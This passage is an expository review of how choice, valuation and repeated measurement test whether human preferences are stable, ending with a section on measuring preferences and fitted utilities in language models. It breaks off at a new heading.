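With both methods, the first kind of person prefers the safer option and the second kind prefers the riskier one. Yet most choices are for the safer option, while most valuations put the riskier one higher. This could happen if the gamble is worth $2 less than the sure amount to the first kind and $2 more to the second, and the noise is normally distributed. The noise would need a standard deviation of about $1.60 in choices and $7.90 in valuations for the first kind, and about $15.90 in choices and $1.60 in valuations for the second.

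In this example, the noise depends on what people prefer. Even if an investigator assumed that it didn't, and that everyone had the same noise distribution for choices and the same one for valuations, the averages of 67.5% and 35% would still be possible. Suppose people choose without error between a gamble and $20, but their valuations are off by up to $10 in either direction, with every error equally likely. The gamble is worth $19.60 to 67.5% of people and $35 to the rest. The first group always take the $20, but they value the gamble below $20 only 52% of the time. The second group always take the gamble and always value it above $20. Valuations therefore favour the $20 for 67.5% × 52%, or about 35%, of people.

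This second example works only if the distribution of preferences is lopsided, with most people close to indifferent and a minority far to one side. If preferences are also symmetric around their mean, the population behaves like one person with the mean preference and symmetric noise, and the two averages must be on the same side of one half.

O'Donoghue and colleagues define the attainable set as the pairs of averages that are possible under given assumptions. The set shrinks as the assumptions become stronger.

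| Assumptions, besides stable preferences | Possible P_v if P_c is 67.5% | Share of all pairs that are possible |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | 17.5% to 100% | 75% |
| Also, noise unrelated to preferences | 33.75% to 100% | 67% |
| Also, preferences symmetric around their mean | 50% to 100% | 50% |
| Identical noise in both methods | 67.5% only | Almost none |

If we assume only that noise is symmetric, the two shares can differ by up to 50 percentage points. If noise is also unrelated to preferences and P_c is the larger share, P_v must be at least the smaller of P_c/2 and 2P_c − 1. Requiring equal shares makes sense only when the noise is identical or in special cases. For example, if preferences are also symmetric with a single peak, and one method is noisier for everyone, the shares are equal only when y equals the mean preference, unless everyone gives the same answer.

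### What 747 comparisons show

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these tests to 323 earlier experiments, 314 from studies of preference reversals and nine from studies of price lists. They also used 424 comparisons in which the same people both made a choice and stated a valuation. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues had collected these for two studies of expected utility, *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024) and *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026).

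Both sets of data appear to support the usual finding, but the attainable sets suggest a different conclusion. The safer option did better in choices than in valuations in 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the newer ones. A two-sided test rejected equal shares in 67% of the earlier experiments and 55% of the newer ones.

| Assumptions, besides stable preferences | Earlier: outside the set | Earlier: significantly outside | Newer: outside the set | Newer: significantly outside |
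|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | 11% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Also, noise unrelated to preferences | 16% | 9% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Also, symmetric preferences | 45% | 20% | 23% | 12% |

The strictest set of assumptions uses the two-period test for a reversal, which requires a significant majority on each side. O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that even under these assumptions, 80% to 90% of the experiments are consistent with stable preferences.

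That conclusion overstates the support for the strictest assumptions. If those assumptions held and preferences were stable in every experiment, the test would reject at most about 5% of the time, or in about 16 of the earlier experiments and 21 of the newer ones. It rejected in about 65 and 51, respectively. So in some experiments, either preferences were not stable or at least one of the assumptions must have failed. When symmetric noise is the only extra assumption, however, the test rejects no more often than chance would allow.

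The test also misses many possible changes in preferences. The 77% and 55% shares in Freeman and colleagues' experiment pass under the strictest assumptions because both are above one half. Under the model, the gap would come from a population that prefers the $3 on average and chooses more noisily when filling in a list, but a real change in preferences could produce the same two figures.

### Using the amounts people state

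Valuations contain more information than the share of people above or below a given amount. In the newer data, O'Donoghue and colleagues could use the average valuation to estimate the mean preference. Under the strictest assumptions described earlier, most people should choose a sure amount above the mean and reject one below it. Choices roughly followed this pattern, with people choosing the safer option 64.5% of the time when the average valuation favoured it and 36.4% of the time when it did not. When the researchers divided the data into 40 groups by distance from the average valuation, the majority chose as predicted in 38 of them.

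A further test looks at people whose own valuation is close to the amount in their choice. Someone who says that a gamble is worth $25 might seem equally likely to choose the gamble or $25. But if the average valuation is $20, a valuation of $25 is probably too high, because people with upward errors are overrepresented among those who state high values. Suppose preferences, valuation noise and choice noise are all normal and independent, each with a standard deviation of $5. People who state $25 then value the gamble at $22.50 on average, and they will choose the $25 about 66% of the time:

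Φ(2.50 / √(5² + 12.5)) ≈ 0.66

Here 12.5 is the remaining variance in what the gamble is worth to people who state $25. By the same reasoning, people who state an amount below the average should choose that amount over the gamble less than half the time.

The data support only half of this prediction. Among people whose valuation was within $1 of the amount in their choice, 63.4% chose the safer option when the amount was above the average valuation. When the amount was below the average, 55.1% chose it, although the prediction was less than half. Only 22 of 40 groups were on the predicted side of one half.

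### The joint-normal model

To estimate how far the two methods disagree, O'Donoghue and colleagues assume that preferences and both kinds of noise are normally distributed and independent of each other. Each person has a threshold c, chooses any sure amount above it, and states a valuation v. In the population, c and v are jointly normal with means μ_c and μ_v. If people's preferences are stable, the means are equal.

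The model predicts the chance that a person who states v will choose y:

P(choose y | v) = Φ[α + β₁(y − v̄) + β₂(y − v)]

where v̄ is the average valuation. The coefficient β₂ shows how well people's own valuations predict their choices, and β₁ allows for the pull towards the average in the previous example. The gap between the two means is

μ_v − μ_c = α / (β₁ + β₂)

If the means are equal, then α is zero and a person who states the average valuation should be as likely to choose that amount as the gamble.

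Estimating α and β₁ separately requires choices at several values of y for the same gamble. The newer data contain 84 such groupings, averaging 815 people each. O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected equal means in 65 of them (77%) with this formula, and in 69 (82%) when they estimated the whole joint distribution by maximum likelihood.

Data can pass the earlier test and fail this one. Suppose the average worth of a gamble is $24 according to valuations and $30 according to choices, with standard deviations of $12 and $24. The experimenter asks 200 people about each of four sure amounts.

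| Sure amount | Valuations favour it | People choose it | Same side of one half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18 | 31% | 31% | Yes |
| $22 | 43% | 37% | Yes |
| $27 | 60% | 45% | No |
| $36 | 84% | 60% | Yes |

At $18, the shares are equal although the means differ by $6. Only the $27 experiment falls outside the strictest attainable set, and with 200 people the difference would usually not be significant. The joint-normal model combines the data from all 800 people and uses the distances between the amounts. It would estimate the $6 gap with a standard error of about $1.35, so a test would almost certainly reject equal means.

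The model often rejected equal means in the real data, but neither choices nor valuations were consistently more risk-averse. Choices were more risk-averse in 54% of groupings by one estimation method and 48% by the other. The direction depended on the question. Choices tended to be more risk-averse when people compared a sure amount with a two-outcome gamble, and valuations tended to be more risk-averse when the gamble had three outcomes. There was no clear tendency when people compared two gambles with two outcomes each.

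The safer option did better in choices than in valuations in 80% of the experiments, but differences in noise probably explain much of this. The estimated spread was about twice as large for choices as for valuations, which brings choice shares closer to one half. Suppose both methods give a gamble an average value of $24, with the standard deviations from the example. Then 40% of people would choose a sure $18 over the gamble, but only 31% would value the gamble below $18. About 70% of the observations in the newer data came from questions like this, where the average valuation favoured the riskier option. In these questions, noisier choices would make the safer option look more popular even if nobody's preferences changed.

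### What a rejection may be rejecting

Each of these tests relies on assumptions besides stable preferences, and the joint-normal model relies on the most. One of that model's assumptions, symmetry, looks doubtful because the median valuation in the pooled data differed from the mean by $2.77. The model compares a mean with the sure amount that half of people would choose, which is a median. A skewed distribution could therefore create an apparent gap of a few dollars, and samples of 800 are large enough to make that gap statistically significant.

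The model also assumes that neither method is biased. O'Donoghue and colleagues contrast it with work by Shubatt and Yang, who explain inconsistencies between valuation tasks by proposing that people have stable preferences but process values imprecisely, which distorts their answers differently in different tasks. A rejection could then mean that people's preferences are stable but a method measures them wrongly, as the economists originally concluded about price lists.

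For gambles with three outcomes, the estimates conflict with stable preferences in a second way. If c and v are the same preference with independent noise added, their covariance equals the variance of that preference, so the covariance cannot exceed the variance of v. But the typical estimates were about 300 for the covariance and 235 for the variance of v. Either the preferences behind choices and valuations differ, or the joint-normal model does not describe these questions well.

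Equal means would not have proved that individuals were stable either, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Across all groupings, the correlation between c and v averaged 0.36. Either identical preferences with a lot of noise or different preferences with less noise could produce a correlation that low, so the low agreement between measures of risk attitudes does not settle whether the preferences are the same.

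### Paired valuations and the Allais paradox

The same problem affects a test of expected utility that compares two questions instead of two methods. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000, and 80% took the sure amount. When the options were a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, 65% chose the chance of $4,000. The second question divides both of the first question's probabilities by four, which cannot reverse a preference under expected utility. This shift towards the riskier option is called the common ratio effect, and it is a version of a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

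Noise can produce part of this shift. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so under the logit model with a constant noise level, someone who takes the sure amount 80% of the time will take the corresponding option in the second question only 59% of the time. If instead the utility of money varies randomly and the chooser maximises expected utility on every draw, the two rates should be equal, and a fall from 80% to 59% would be evidence against expected utility.

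In their 2024 study, McGranaghan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking for valuations. A person might state what sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of some prize, and then what amount, at a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of the same prize. Under expected utility, the two amounts are equal, so the average answers should be equal too if the noise in each answer averages zero. The 900 participants showed no systematic common ratio effect in their valuations.

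Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) object in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that noise may affect utility rather than the stated amount. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the prize in dollars. An 80% chance of $25 has an expected utility of 4, so it is worth $16. If noise adds or subtracts 0.2 units of utility, the person states $17.64 or $14.44, an average of $16.04. Dividing the probabilities by four, to 20% for the $25 and 25% for the stated amount, gives the same noise four times the effect on the square root of the stated amount. The person then states $23.04 or $10.24, an average of $16.64, so the averages differ even though the person obeys expected utility.

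Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, with suitable noise and risk aversion, the two averages can take any positive values, including values above the prize itself, which few people would state if they understood the question. In the square-root example, the bias also creates a false common ratio effect, so it would not explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found no effect.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend going back to choices and applying the one-half rule. Under this rule, a choice pattern counts as a common ratio effect only if most people choose the safer option in the first question and the riskier one in the second. They applied this test to 143 experiments from a 2023 survey by Pavlo Blavatskyy and colleagues. The safer option lost support between the two questions in 79% of the experiments, but the majority switched to the riskier option in only 41%. In another 7%, it switched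 to the safer option. In McGranaghan and colleagues' 2024 data, the majority switched to the riskier option in 10% of comparisons and to the safer option in another 10%.

The one-half rule works for one person under a wide range of noise models, but the majority choice in a mixed population can switch even if nobody's preferences change. In an example that Echenique and Tserenjigmid discuss, two-thirds of people prefer the safer option in both questions. They always choose it in the first question but only half the time in the second. Everyone else always chooses the riskier option, so the safer option gets two-thirds of the choices in the first question and one-third in the second.

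They reply that a test which allows for such populations can hardly ever reject expected utility. In 10,000 simulated experiments with a chooser who violated expected utility, that test rejected it three times, while the one-half rule rejected it 9,727 times. The simulation shows that the more cautious test has little power. But because every simulated choice came from the same underlying preference, it cannot show how often the one-half rule wrongly rejects expected utility when people differ.

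The choice of questions also matters. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated what a person who follows prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility, would choose for 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Only 383 combinations produced the common ratio effect, because in most of the rest one option was much better than the other. Earlier experimenters had usually chosen combinations whose two options were close in expected value.

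In their 2026 study, McGranaghan and colleagues asked 2,102 people for valuations over a wider range of probabilities. This time they found a common ratio effect on average, which was strongest when they scaled the probabilities down the most and vanished when they scaled them down only a little. The same people's choices led to the same conclusions about average behaviour. The researchers had used pilot data to pick choice questions in which noise would bias the results upwards about as often as downwards.

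Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences*, applied the response-time criterion to each person separately instead of averaging over people. They found that noise could not explain the common ratio effect in some individuals, given the criterion's assumption about response times.

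## What repeated measurement shows about people

The most direct way to study stability is to ask people the same question again, in the same way, and see whether their answers change. The gap can be a few minutes or many years. Studies with long gaps usually collect fewer choices from each person and rely more on averages and correlations, so they reveal less about whether any individual kept the same ordering.

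### Within a session

The usual starting point is Mosteller and Nogee's experiment, which Moscati describes in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. Between February and May 1949, ten Harvard students and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard repeatedly decided whether to accept a bet. The experimenters showed them a hand of poker dice and a prize. Anyone who accepted rolled five dice, won the prize if they beat the hand, and lost five cents if they did not.

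For each hand, the experimenters looked for the prize at which a person accepted the bet half the time. Suppose the chance of beating the hand is one in three, and losing five cents has a utility of −1. If the person is indifferent to the bet, the prize must have a utility of 2, because a third of 2 balances two-thirds of 1. Seven hands gave seven points on each person's utility curve. One student chose so erratically that no curve could fit the choices. The other curves predicted choices between more complicated bets in roughly the right direction, though less accurately than Mosteller and Nogee had hoped. The experimenters drew one curve per person for the whole experiment, so they assumed rather than tested a common scale across sessions.

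Later experimenters repeated whole sets of questions. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, had people make the same 100 choices between pairs of gambles on two occasions. In experiments of this kind, people commonly change 15% to 30% of their answers, even when only minutes have passed.

Hey (2001), in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, asked people the same questions five times. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, ran two experiments. In the first, which used gambles based on Hey's, they analysed the choices of 155 people who answered 47 questions four times in one session. In the second, 28 people answered 72 questions 12 times, over three days in one week. The questions in the second experiment came from a set that Glöckner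 and Pachur had used in 2012.

| Experiment | Times people saw each question | Same choice on two occasions | Error rate if preferences never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hey | 5 | 89.8% | 5% |
| Spicer and colleagues, first | 4 | 80.7% | 11% |
| Glöckner and Pachur | 2 | 79% | 12% |
| Spicer and colleagues, second | 12 | 76.0% | 14% |

Hey's figure is the highest partly because it compares only neighbouring rounds. The last column uses the true-and-error formula, which assumes that everyone has one fixed preference on each question and the same error rate on all of them. The column's figures depend heavily on that assumption, because an agreement rate of 80.7% would also arise if people tossed a coin on 39% of the questions and always gave the same answer on the rest.

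*Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity* (Ballinger and Wilcox, 1997) gives a reason to distrust such averages. The study used data from common ratio questions to test six restrictions on choice probabilities that researchers use to draw conclusions from noisy choices. The data supported two, one for groups and one for individuals. They supported none of the restrictions on how people differ, but a group analysis is informative only if those restrictions hold.

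Reversal rates therefore measure how much variation a model has to explain. They don't test whether choices share a common ordering or a common scale. Even 12 repetitions are too few to test one person's ordering of one pair. If someone in Spicer and colleagues' second experiment had picked option a all four times on Monday and option b all four times on Wednesday, neither day's choices would have differed significantly from chance at the 5% level in an exact one-sided test, because a person choosing at random would pick a given option all four times with a probability of 6.25%.

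The experiments help rule out question order as an explanation of the variation. Experimenters usually shuffle the questions in each round, and an amount of money can look larger after a series of small ones. To test whether this matters, Spicer and colleagues repeated some rounds in the same order and others in a different order. Matching the order made no difference to how often people repeated their choices, and the statistical evidence for no effect was strong.

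Each extra round between two askings of the same question lowered agreement by nearly three percentage points in the first experiment and by less than one point in the second. After adjustment for the number of rounds in between, it made no difference whether the two askings fell on the same day. If tastes drifted steadily over time, agreement should have fallen more overnight than over a few minutes. The result fits better with change that comes from answering the questions, though the sample of 28 people is small. Separating such change from error requires repeating questions within each round as well as across rounds, as in Birnbaum's block experiments.

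### Whether practice reveals a preference

The economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people discover their preferences. Under his hypothesis, choices in an unfamiliar task are unstable and short-sighted at first, then settle as people get practice, incentives and feedback. The hypothesis predicts that choices will become more consistent and that the preferences people settle on will be free of the anomalies experimenters find among beginners.

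The evidence for the first prediction is fairly good. Hey found that consistency generally rose over the five rounds, although it varied a lot between people and some remained noisy. In both of Spicer and colleagues' experiments, choices in neighbouring rounds agreed more often later in the task. Their estimates imply that agreement rose by three or four percentage points over the four rounds of the first experiment and by about five points over the 12 rounds of the second.

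The results gave less support to the second prediction. In the first experiment, people became less likely to choose the gamble with the higher expected value, by 1.7 percentage points per round, and more likely to choose the gamble with the smaller chance of the worst prize, by 2.2 points per round. In the second experiment, how often people chose the gamble with the higher expected value did not change reliably, and they became slightly more likely to choose the gamble whose worst outcome was better. Spicer and colleagues suggest that people may have been settling on simple rules for avoiding bad outcomes.

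Some of the same changes could occur if a person's preferences stayed fixed and their choices became less noisy. Suppose someone prefers the safer of two gambles, although the riskier one has a higher expected value, and at first chooses the safer one 65% of the time. If the noise level halves, they will choose the safer one 78% of the time. The share of their choices that maximize expected value then falls from 35% to 22%, even though their utilities have not changed.

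Spicer and colleagues also fitted a utility curve to each person's choices over the whole experiment. If that curve were correct and fixed, a fall in noise would make people choose the gamble with the higher expected utility more often on every question. The rate of such choices rose by 0.3 points per round in the first experiment and fell by 0.2 in the second, and neither change was reliably different from zero. This is mild evidence against the simplest account, in which people maximise expected utility with a fixed curve and only the noise falls. Testing directly for a common scale would require the log-odds of choice for individual pairs.

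These experiments gave no feedback during practice, though Plott thought feedback important. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025) included it in *Experimental methods*. In their study, 97 economics students in Bari made a risky choice, went through 24 unpaid practice rounds, and then made the same kind of choice again. In each practice round, the students rolled a 20-sided die and wrote down what they would have won. The researchers measured risk preference in four ways. In two, students picked one gamble from a list of five or six, and the other two were price lists with 10 or 20 rows.

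With three of the methods, choices did not shift systematically. With the list of five gambles, they shifted slightly towards riskier gambles (p = 0.051). Individuals can change their answers even when the average stays the same. On both gamble lists, the correlation between first and final choices was lower than the 0.55 that Charness and colleagues found in an earlier experiment with the same practice procedure. Caferra and colleagues take a low correlation as a sign that practice had a stronger effect. But noise alone would also lower the correlation, and the experiment had no group that chose twice without practice.

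Students who made mistakes recording their results during practice were more likely to become more risk-averse on the price lists. Random errors could explain this even if their tastes had not changed, because on the ten-row list such errors would move someone who cares only about expected value from four safe choices towards five.

Feedback has sometimes reduced anomalies. In some experiments, the common ratio effect weakened when people saw how their gambles turned out. But Sugden and his coauthors studied preference reversals in repeated markets, where people have both feedback and incentives, and their results made them doubt that such markets generally reveal preferences without anomalies. Caferra and colleagues also cite work by Delaney and coauthors in which people did not fully discover their preferences when exploring the options was costly.

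A person can steadily hold a preference that isn't sensible, so removing noise doesn't necessarily leave sensible preferences behind. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency to test models of risky decision*, found that most people systematically violated stochastic dominance even after a correction for random error. They chose one gamble over another that offered at least as good a chance of reaching every prize level and a better chance of reaching some.

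### Under time pressure

A deadline might make people choose less carefully, or it might change what they want. An experimenter can tell these effects apart with two questions, one where people favour the safe option and one where they favour the risky one, much as Andersson and colleagues did with two kinds of price list. The table shows an invented example.

| Safe option chosen | No deadline | Deadline doubles the noise | Deadline reduces risk aversion |
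|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 80% | 67% | 67% |
| Second question | 30% | 40% | 18% |

Only the change in noise moves the two rates in opposite directions. An experimenter who asked only the first question would see the rate fall from 80% to 67% in either case and could easily report that time pressure makes people take more risks.

Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021), in *Distinguishing Three Effects of Time Pressure on Risk Taking*, add a third possibility, that people switch to a different strategy. Someone in a hurry might look only at the worst outcome of each gamble. This would change their choices a lot when the worst outcomes differ and hardly at all when they are the same, so neither a single noise level nor a single measure of risk aversion would describe their choices well.

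Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues estimated noise and risk preference separately in *The Effect of Fast and Slow Decisions on Risk Taking* (2017), which reports experiments with more than 1,700 people in three countries. They randomly assigned people to answer within seven seconds or to wait at least seven or 20 seconds before answering. Time pressure made people more risk-averse when they could gain money and more willing to take risks when they could lose it. The result for gains was weaker and less robust.

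If the model of noise is right, this is evidence against a common scale across deadlines. But initial bias could also explain the result, if people habitually take sure gains and gamble to avoid sure losses, and have less time to override these habits under a deadline. Testing this explanation requires at least three deadlines with different amounts of noise, but the two waiting times gave similar results. The experiments also compared different people under different deadlines, so they can't show whether any individual's ordering changed.

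### From one day to the next

In 2020, researchers in the Netherlands measured risk and time preferences daily in a sample of 2,266 people. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) compares the answers with the daily change in the number of people in hospital with Covid-19. The main method was a convex time budget, in which people divide money between an earlier and a later date at different rates of return. The researchers inferred patience from how much people left for later, and the curvature of utility from how much the division changed with the rate of return.

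Risk aversion, patience and time consistency all changed from day to day, along with the hospital figures. (People are time-consistent if their willingness to wait, say, a week doesn't depend on whether the week starts now or later.) Preferences looked stable in comparisons of the averages of whole survey waves, and answers to simpler questions about the same preferences showed no change at all.

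Wave averages can hide this kind of movement because differences between days cancel out. If a measure of risk aversion is 0.4 on half the days and 0.6 on the others, every wave will average about 0.5. Treating preferences as stable is then adequate for estimating the monthly average but not for predicting tomorrow's choices.

Random error unrelated to the news would not follow the hospital figures, but the amount of error might if worried people answered less carefully. Careless answers tend to divide the money more evenly, which could inflate the estimated curvature of utility. The simpler questions may have been too coarse to detect a real change, or they may have been less prone to this bias. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* favours the explanation that preferences really changed, and attributes the change to fear and uncertainty. The estimated parameters describe how strongly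 people value risk and delay, so the findings bear on a common scale. They don't test a common ordering, because measured risk aversion can change every day without reversing a choice between two particular options.

### Over years

Studies over longer periods usually report a test–retest correlation. Researchers give many people the same measure twice and calculate how closely the two sets of scores are related. A correlation of 1 means that people kept exactly the same positions relative to one another.

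People can keep the same rank relative to one another even when a person's own ordering of options changes. Suppose a gamble is worth $20 to Ann, $30 to Ben and $40 to Cara in one year, and $25, $35 and $45 in the next. The correlation between the two years' values is 1, and Ann's is the lowest both times. But she would choose a sure $22 over the gamble in the first year and the gamble over $22 in the second, so her ordering of those two options has reversed.

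A low correlation is just as ambiguous. If nobody's preferences change and errors are independent, the expected correlation is

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

If true scores and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the reliability is 0.5. In a group of people who are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in their true scores, it is only 0.2. In both groups, each person's true score is perfectly stable and the errors are equally large. Reliability is lower in the second group only because its members differ less from one another.

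Researchers can correct a correlation for unreliability by dividing it by the geometric mean of the two measures' reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

If the correlation between two years is 0.5 and the measure has a reliability of 0.6 in each year, the correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Many people could still change at that correlation. Suppose the scores are people's valuations of a gamble, normally distributed with the same average in both years, and the alternative is a sure amount equal to that average. A third of people would value the gamble above the sure amount in one year and below it in the other if the correlation were 0.5, and 19% would if it were 0.83. In this example, measurement error accounts for many of the apparent reversals, but almost one person in five really did change their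 ordering of the two options.

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni et al., 2025) is the largest collection of such data. It covers 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 people in 33 long-running surveys. In some measures, people report how willing they are to take risks. In others, they report how often they do risky things, such as smoking or drinking. The rest are behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or deciding how far to pump up a simulated balloon before it bursts.

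Bagaïni and colleagues separated random error from gradual change with a model of how the correlation falls over time. One way to write it is

r(t) = R × [1 − C × (1 − sᵗ)]

where R is the reliability, C is the share of the reliable differences between people that can change, and s is how much of that part survives each year. If R is 0.6, C is 0.5 and s is 0.8, the correlation is 0.54 after one year and 0.40 after five, and it eventually levels off at 0.30. Error lowers the whole curve from the start, while changing preferences make it slope downwards.

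| Type of measure | Reliability (95% interval) | Average correlation with other measures of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks | 0.61 (0.52–0.70) | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency of risky behaviour | 0.60 (0.42–0.78) | 0.21 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.25 (0.17–0.34) | 0.20 |

The estimates of change were similar for all three types, so the tasks look less stable mostly because their measurements contain more error. Correlations for the tasks also fell less as the gap between measurements grew. A retest correlation of 0.25 therefore doesn't show that people's preferences about lotteries change quickly. However, the evidence on tasks is limited, because only 1,674 of the 74,264 correlations came from them, mostly over shorter gaps.

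The averages also hide large differences in reliability between kinds of behaviour. Reports of smoking had a reliability of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for reports of unethical behaviour. A person may keep smoking because of addiction, so high reliability doesn't necessarily reflect a stable preference for risk.

If errors are independent and preferences don't change in the meantime, averaging seven repetitions of a task would raise its reliability from 0.25 to 0.70. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, found a similar gain from combining many measures. They gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 and retested 109 of them after six months. The average correlation between the two sessions was 0.68 for stated willingness to take risks, 0.65 for reported behaviour and 0.46 for tasks. It was 0.85 for a general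 factor that captured what the measures had in common. But the tasks contributed little or nothing to that factor, so its stability mainly reflects how consistently people describe themselves.

Different measures of risk-taking often rank people differently. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 across all pairs of measures, and correlations of about 0.1 or less between measures of different types. They also found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in these correlations, which suggests that measurement error is not the main reason the rankings differ.

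For the tasks alone, the corrected correlation depends heavily on the reliability estimate. If two tasks correlate at 0.20 and each has a reliability of 0.25, the corrected correlation is 0.80, higher than the 0.67 for stated willingness. With a reliability of 0.34, the top of the estimated interval, it falls to 0.59, and at the bottom of the interval it rises to 1.18, which is impossible for a correlation. Frey and colleagues had the same problem and cite advice to correct only measures with reliabilities of at least 0.7. The gap between tasks and self-reports is easier to interpret. A correlation of 0.1 between them rises to only about 0.26 after correction, so they seem to measure largely different things. This gap also remained after correction in Frey and colleagues' data.

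None of these correlations tests whether an individual has the same ordering or the same scale across repeated measurements. Test–retest surveys that estimate how people weigh attributes come closer to testing the scale, but usually for a group rather than an individual.

### When choosing seems to change preferences

Measuring a preference may also change it. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let them choose one of two to keep, and then asked them to rate the appliances again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen appliances and fall for the rejected ones. Psychologists call this widening gap "spreading" and have usually explained it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having turned down something attractive. For decades, many similar experiments seemed to confirm that choosing changes what people like.

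In 2010, M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen proved that the same pattern appears when preferences are stable. They assumed only that ratings are noisy and that choices depend at least partly on the same preferences as the ratings. Suppose a person gives two appliances the same first rating. The person probably prefers one slightly, but the rating was too imprecise to show it. The choice then provides new information, because the person is more likely to pick the appliance they prefer.

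Let u be the fixed value of each appliance to that person. If errors in the second ratings average zero, the expected gap in those ratings is

E[u(chosen) − u(rejected)]

Suppose a person likes one appliance one point more than another, but gave both the same first rating, and chooses the better-liked one 80% of the time. When the person rates them again, the chosen appliance should score higher than the rejected one by an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 points, compared with zero in the first ratings. The person already liked one appliance more before choosing, and the choice only gave the experimenter evidence of which one it probably was. If people chose by tossing a coin, the expected gap between the chosen and rejected appliances would be zero.

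Removing this artefact requires a control group that rates everything twice before choosing. The experimenter again calculates how far the ratings of chosen and rejected items moved apart. Any spreading in this group must come from the artefact, since nobody had chosen before the second rating. Chen and Risen found such spreading, as their proof predicted. The effect of choosing is the extra spreading among people who chose after the first rating but before the second. This comparison may underestimate the effect, because people in the control group might choose an item to be consistent with the rating they have just given.

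Tali Sharot and colleagues (2010) used a different solution in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* They told people they were choosing between two holiday destinations shown too briefly to see. The screen actually showed no destinations, so the choices could not reflect people's preferences. People still rated a destination more highly after learning that they had "chosen" it, but not when a computer had made the choice for them.

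In *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies that avoided the artefact, with 2,191 participants, and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. Choosing therefore does seem to change preferences, although the original experiments could not have shown it. These studies test whether ratings move, which bears on a common scale. They don't usually test a common ordering, because the average rating of chosen items can rise without reversing anyone's ranking.

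This effect is another possible reason why people become more consistent as they repeat a set of questions. Someone who picks a gamble may come to like it slightly more and so pick it again, without having discovered a preference they already had.

The artefact can appear in any study that uses noisy answers from one period to decide what to compare in the next. Suppose a person chooses the first option 60% of the time in each of many pairs. If each pair comes up five times in the first month, the person will choose the first option all five times in about 8% of the pairs. An analyst who follows only those pairs will see the rate of first-option choices fall from 100% to about 60% in the second month, although the person's underlying choice rates have not changed. To avoid this, the analyst can use half of the first month's answers to select the pairs and the other half as the baseline.

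## What the tests show about language models

In studies of language models, a "preference" is only a pattern in the model's choices. A model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). It picks tokens partly at random, so its answers to the same question can vary. The probabilities of its answers also change with the wording of the question and the order of the options. Researchers can ask a model to make the same choice thousands of times, starting a new conversation each time so that it has no memory of its earlier answers. If the prompt and settings are fixed, the answers are independent draws from one distribution, which avoids the dispute over whether people's repeated choices are independent. Some researchers instead read the probability of each answer directly from the model.

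A setting called temperature controls the randomness. If the model answers with one token, A or B, the log-odds of A are

L_T(A,B) = (z_A − z_B) / T

where T is the temperature and z_A and z_B are the model's scores for the two tokens. Temperature therefore plays exactly the role of the noise level in the logit model. Changing it multiplies the log-odds for every prompt by the same factor, whatever the scores are, so stable results across temperatures are no evidence of stable preferences. Comparisons across wordings, option orders and tasks are more informative.

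### Fitting one scale to many choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which included a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a kayak. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers fitted the version of Thurstone's law in which each outcome's utility varies independently, with its own mean μ and variance.

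In larger models, the fitted utilities predicted more of the choices held out of the fit. Cycles also became rarer, making up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

High accuracy is evidence for an ordering, but neither measure provides much evidence for a utility scale. The accuracy score counts only whether the model's majority choice goes to the outcome with the higher μ, so any other numbers in the same order would score equally well. The cycle rate depends on noise as well as utilities. If the log-odds for three pairs are 1, 0.5 and 1.5, three independent choices form a cycle 17% of the time. Halving the noise cuts this to 6% without changing any utility. Larger models chose more decisively, so part of the fall in cycles may reflect lower noise.

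The researchers also refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, relabelling the options or putting pages of software code before them. The fitted means correlated strongly across all these versions. These correlations are better evidence for a common scale, because a change in noise alone would leave the correlation at 1. But when outcomes range from an asteroid impact to a gift of $500,000, the correlation can stay high even if many outcomes with similar utilities swap ranks.

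### Bias towards a position or an answer

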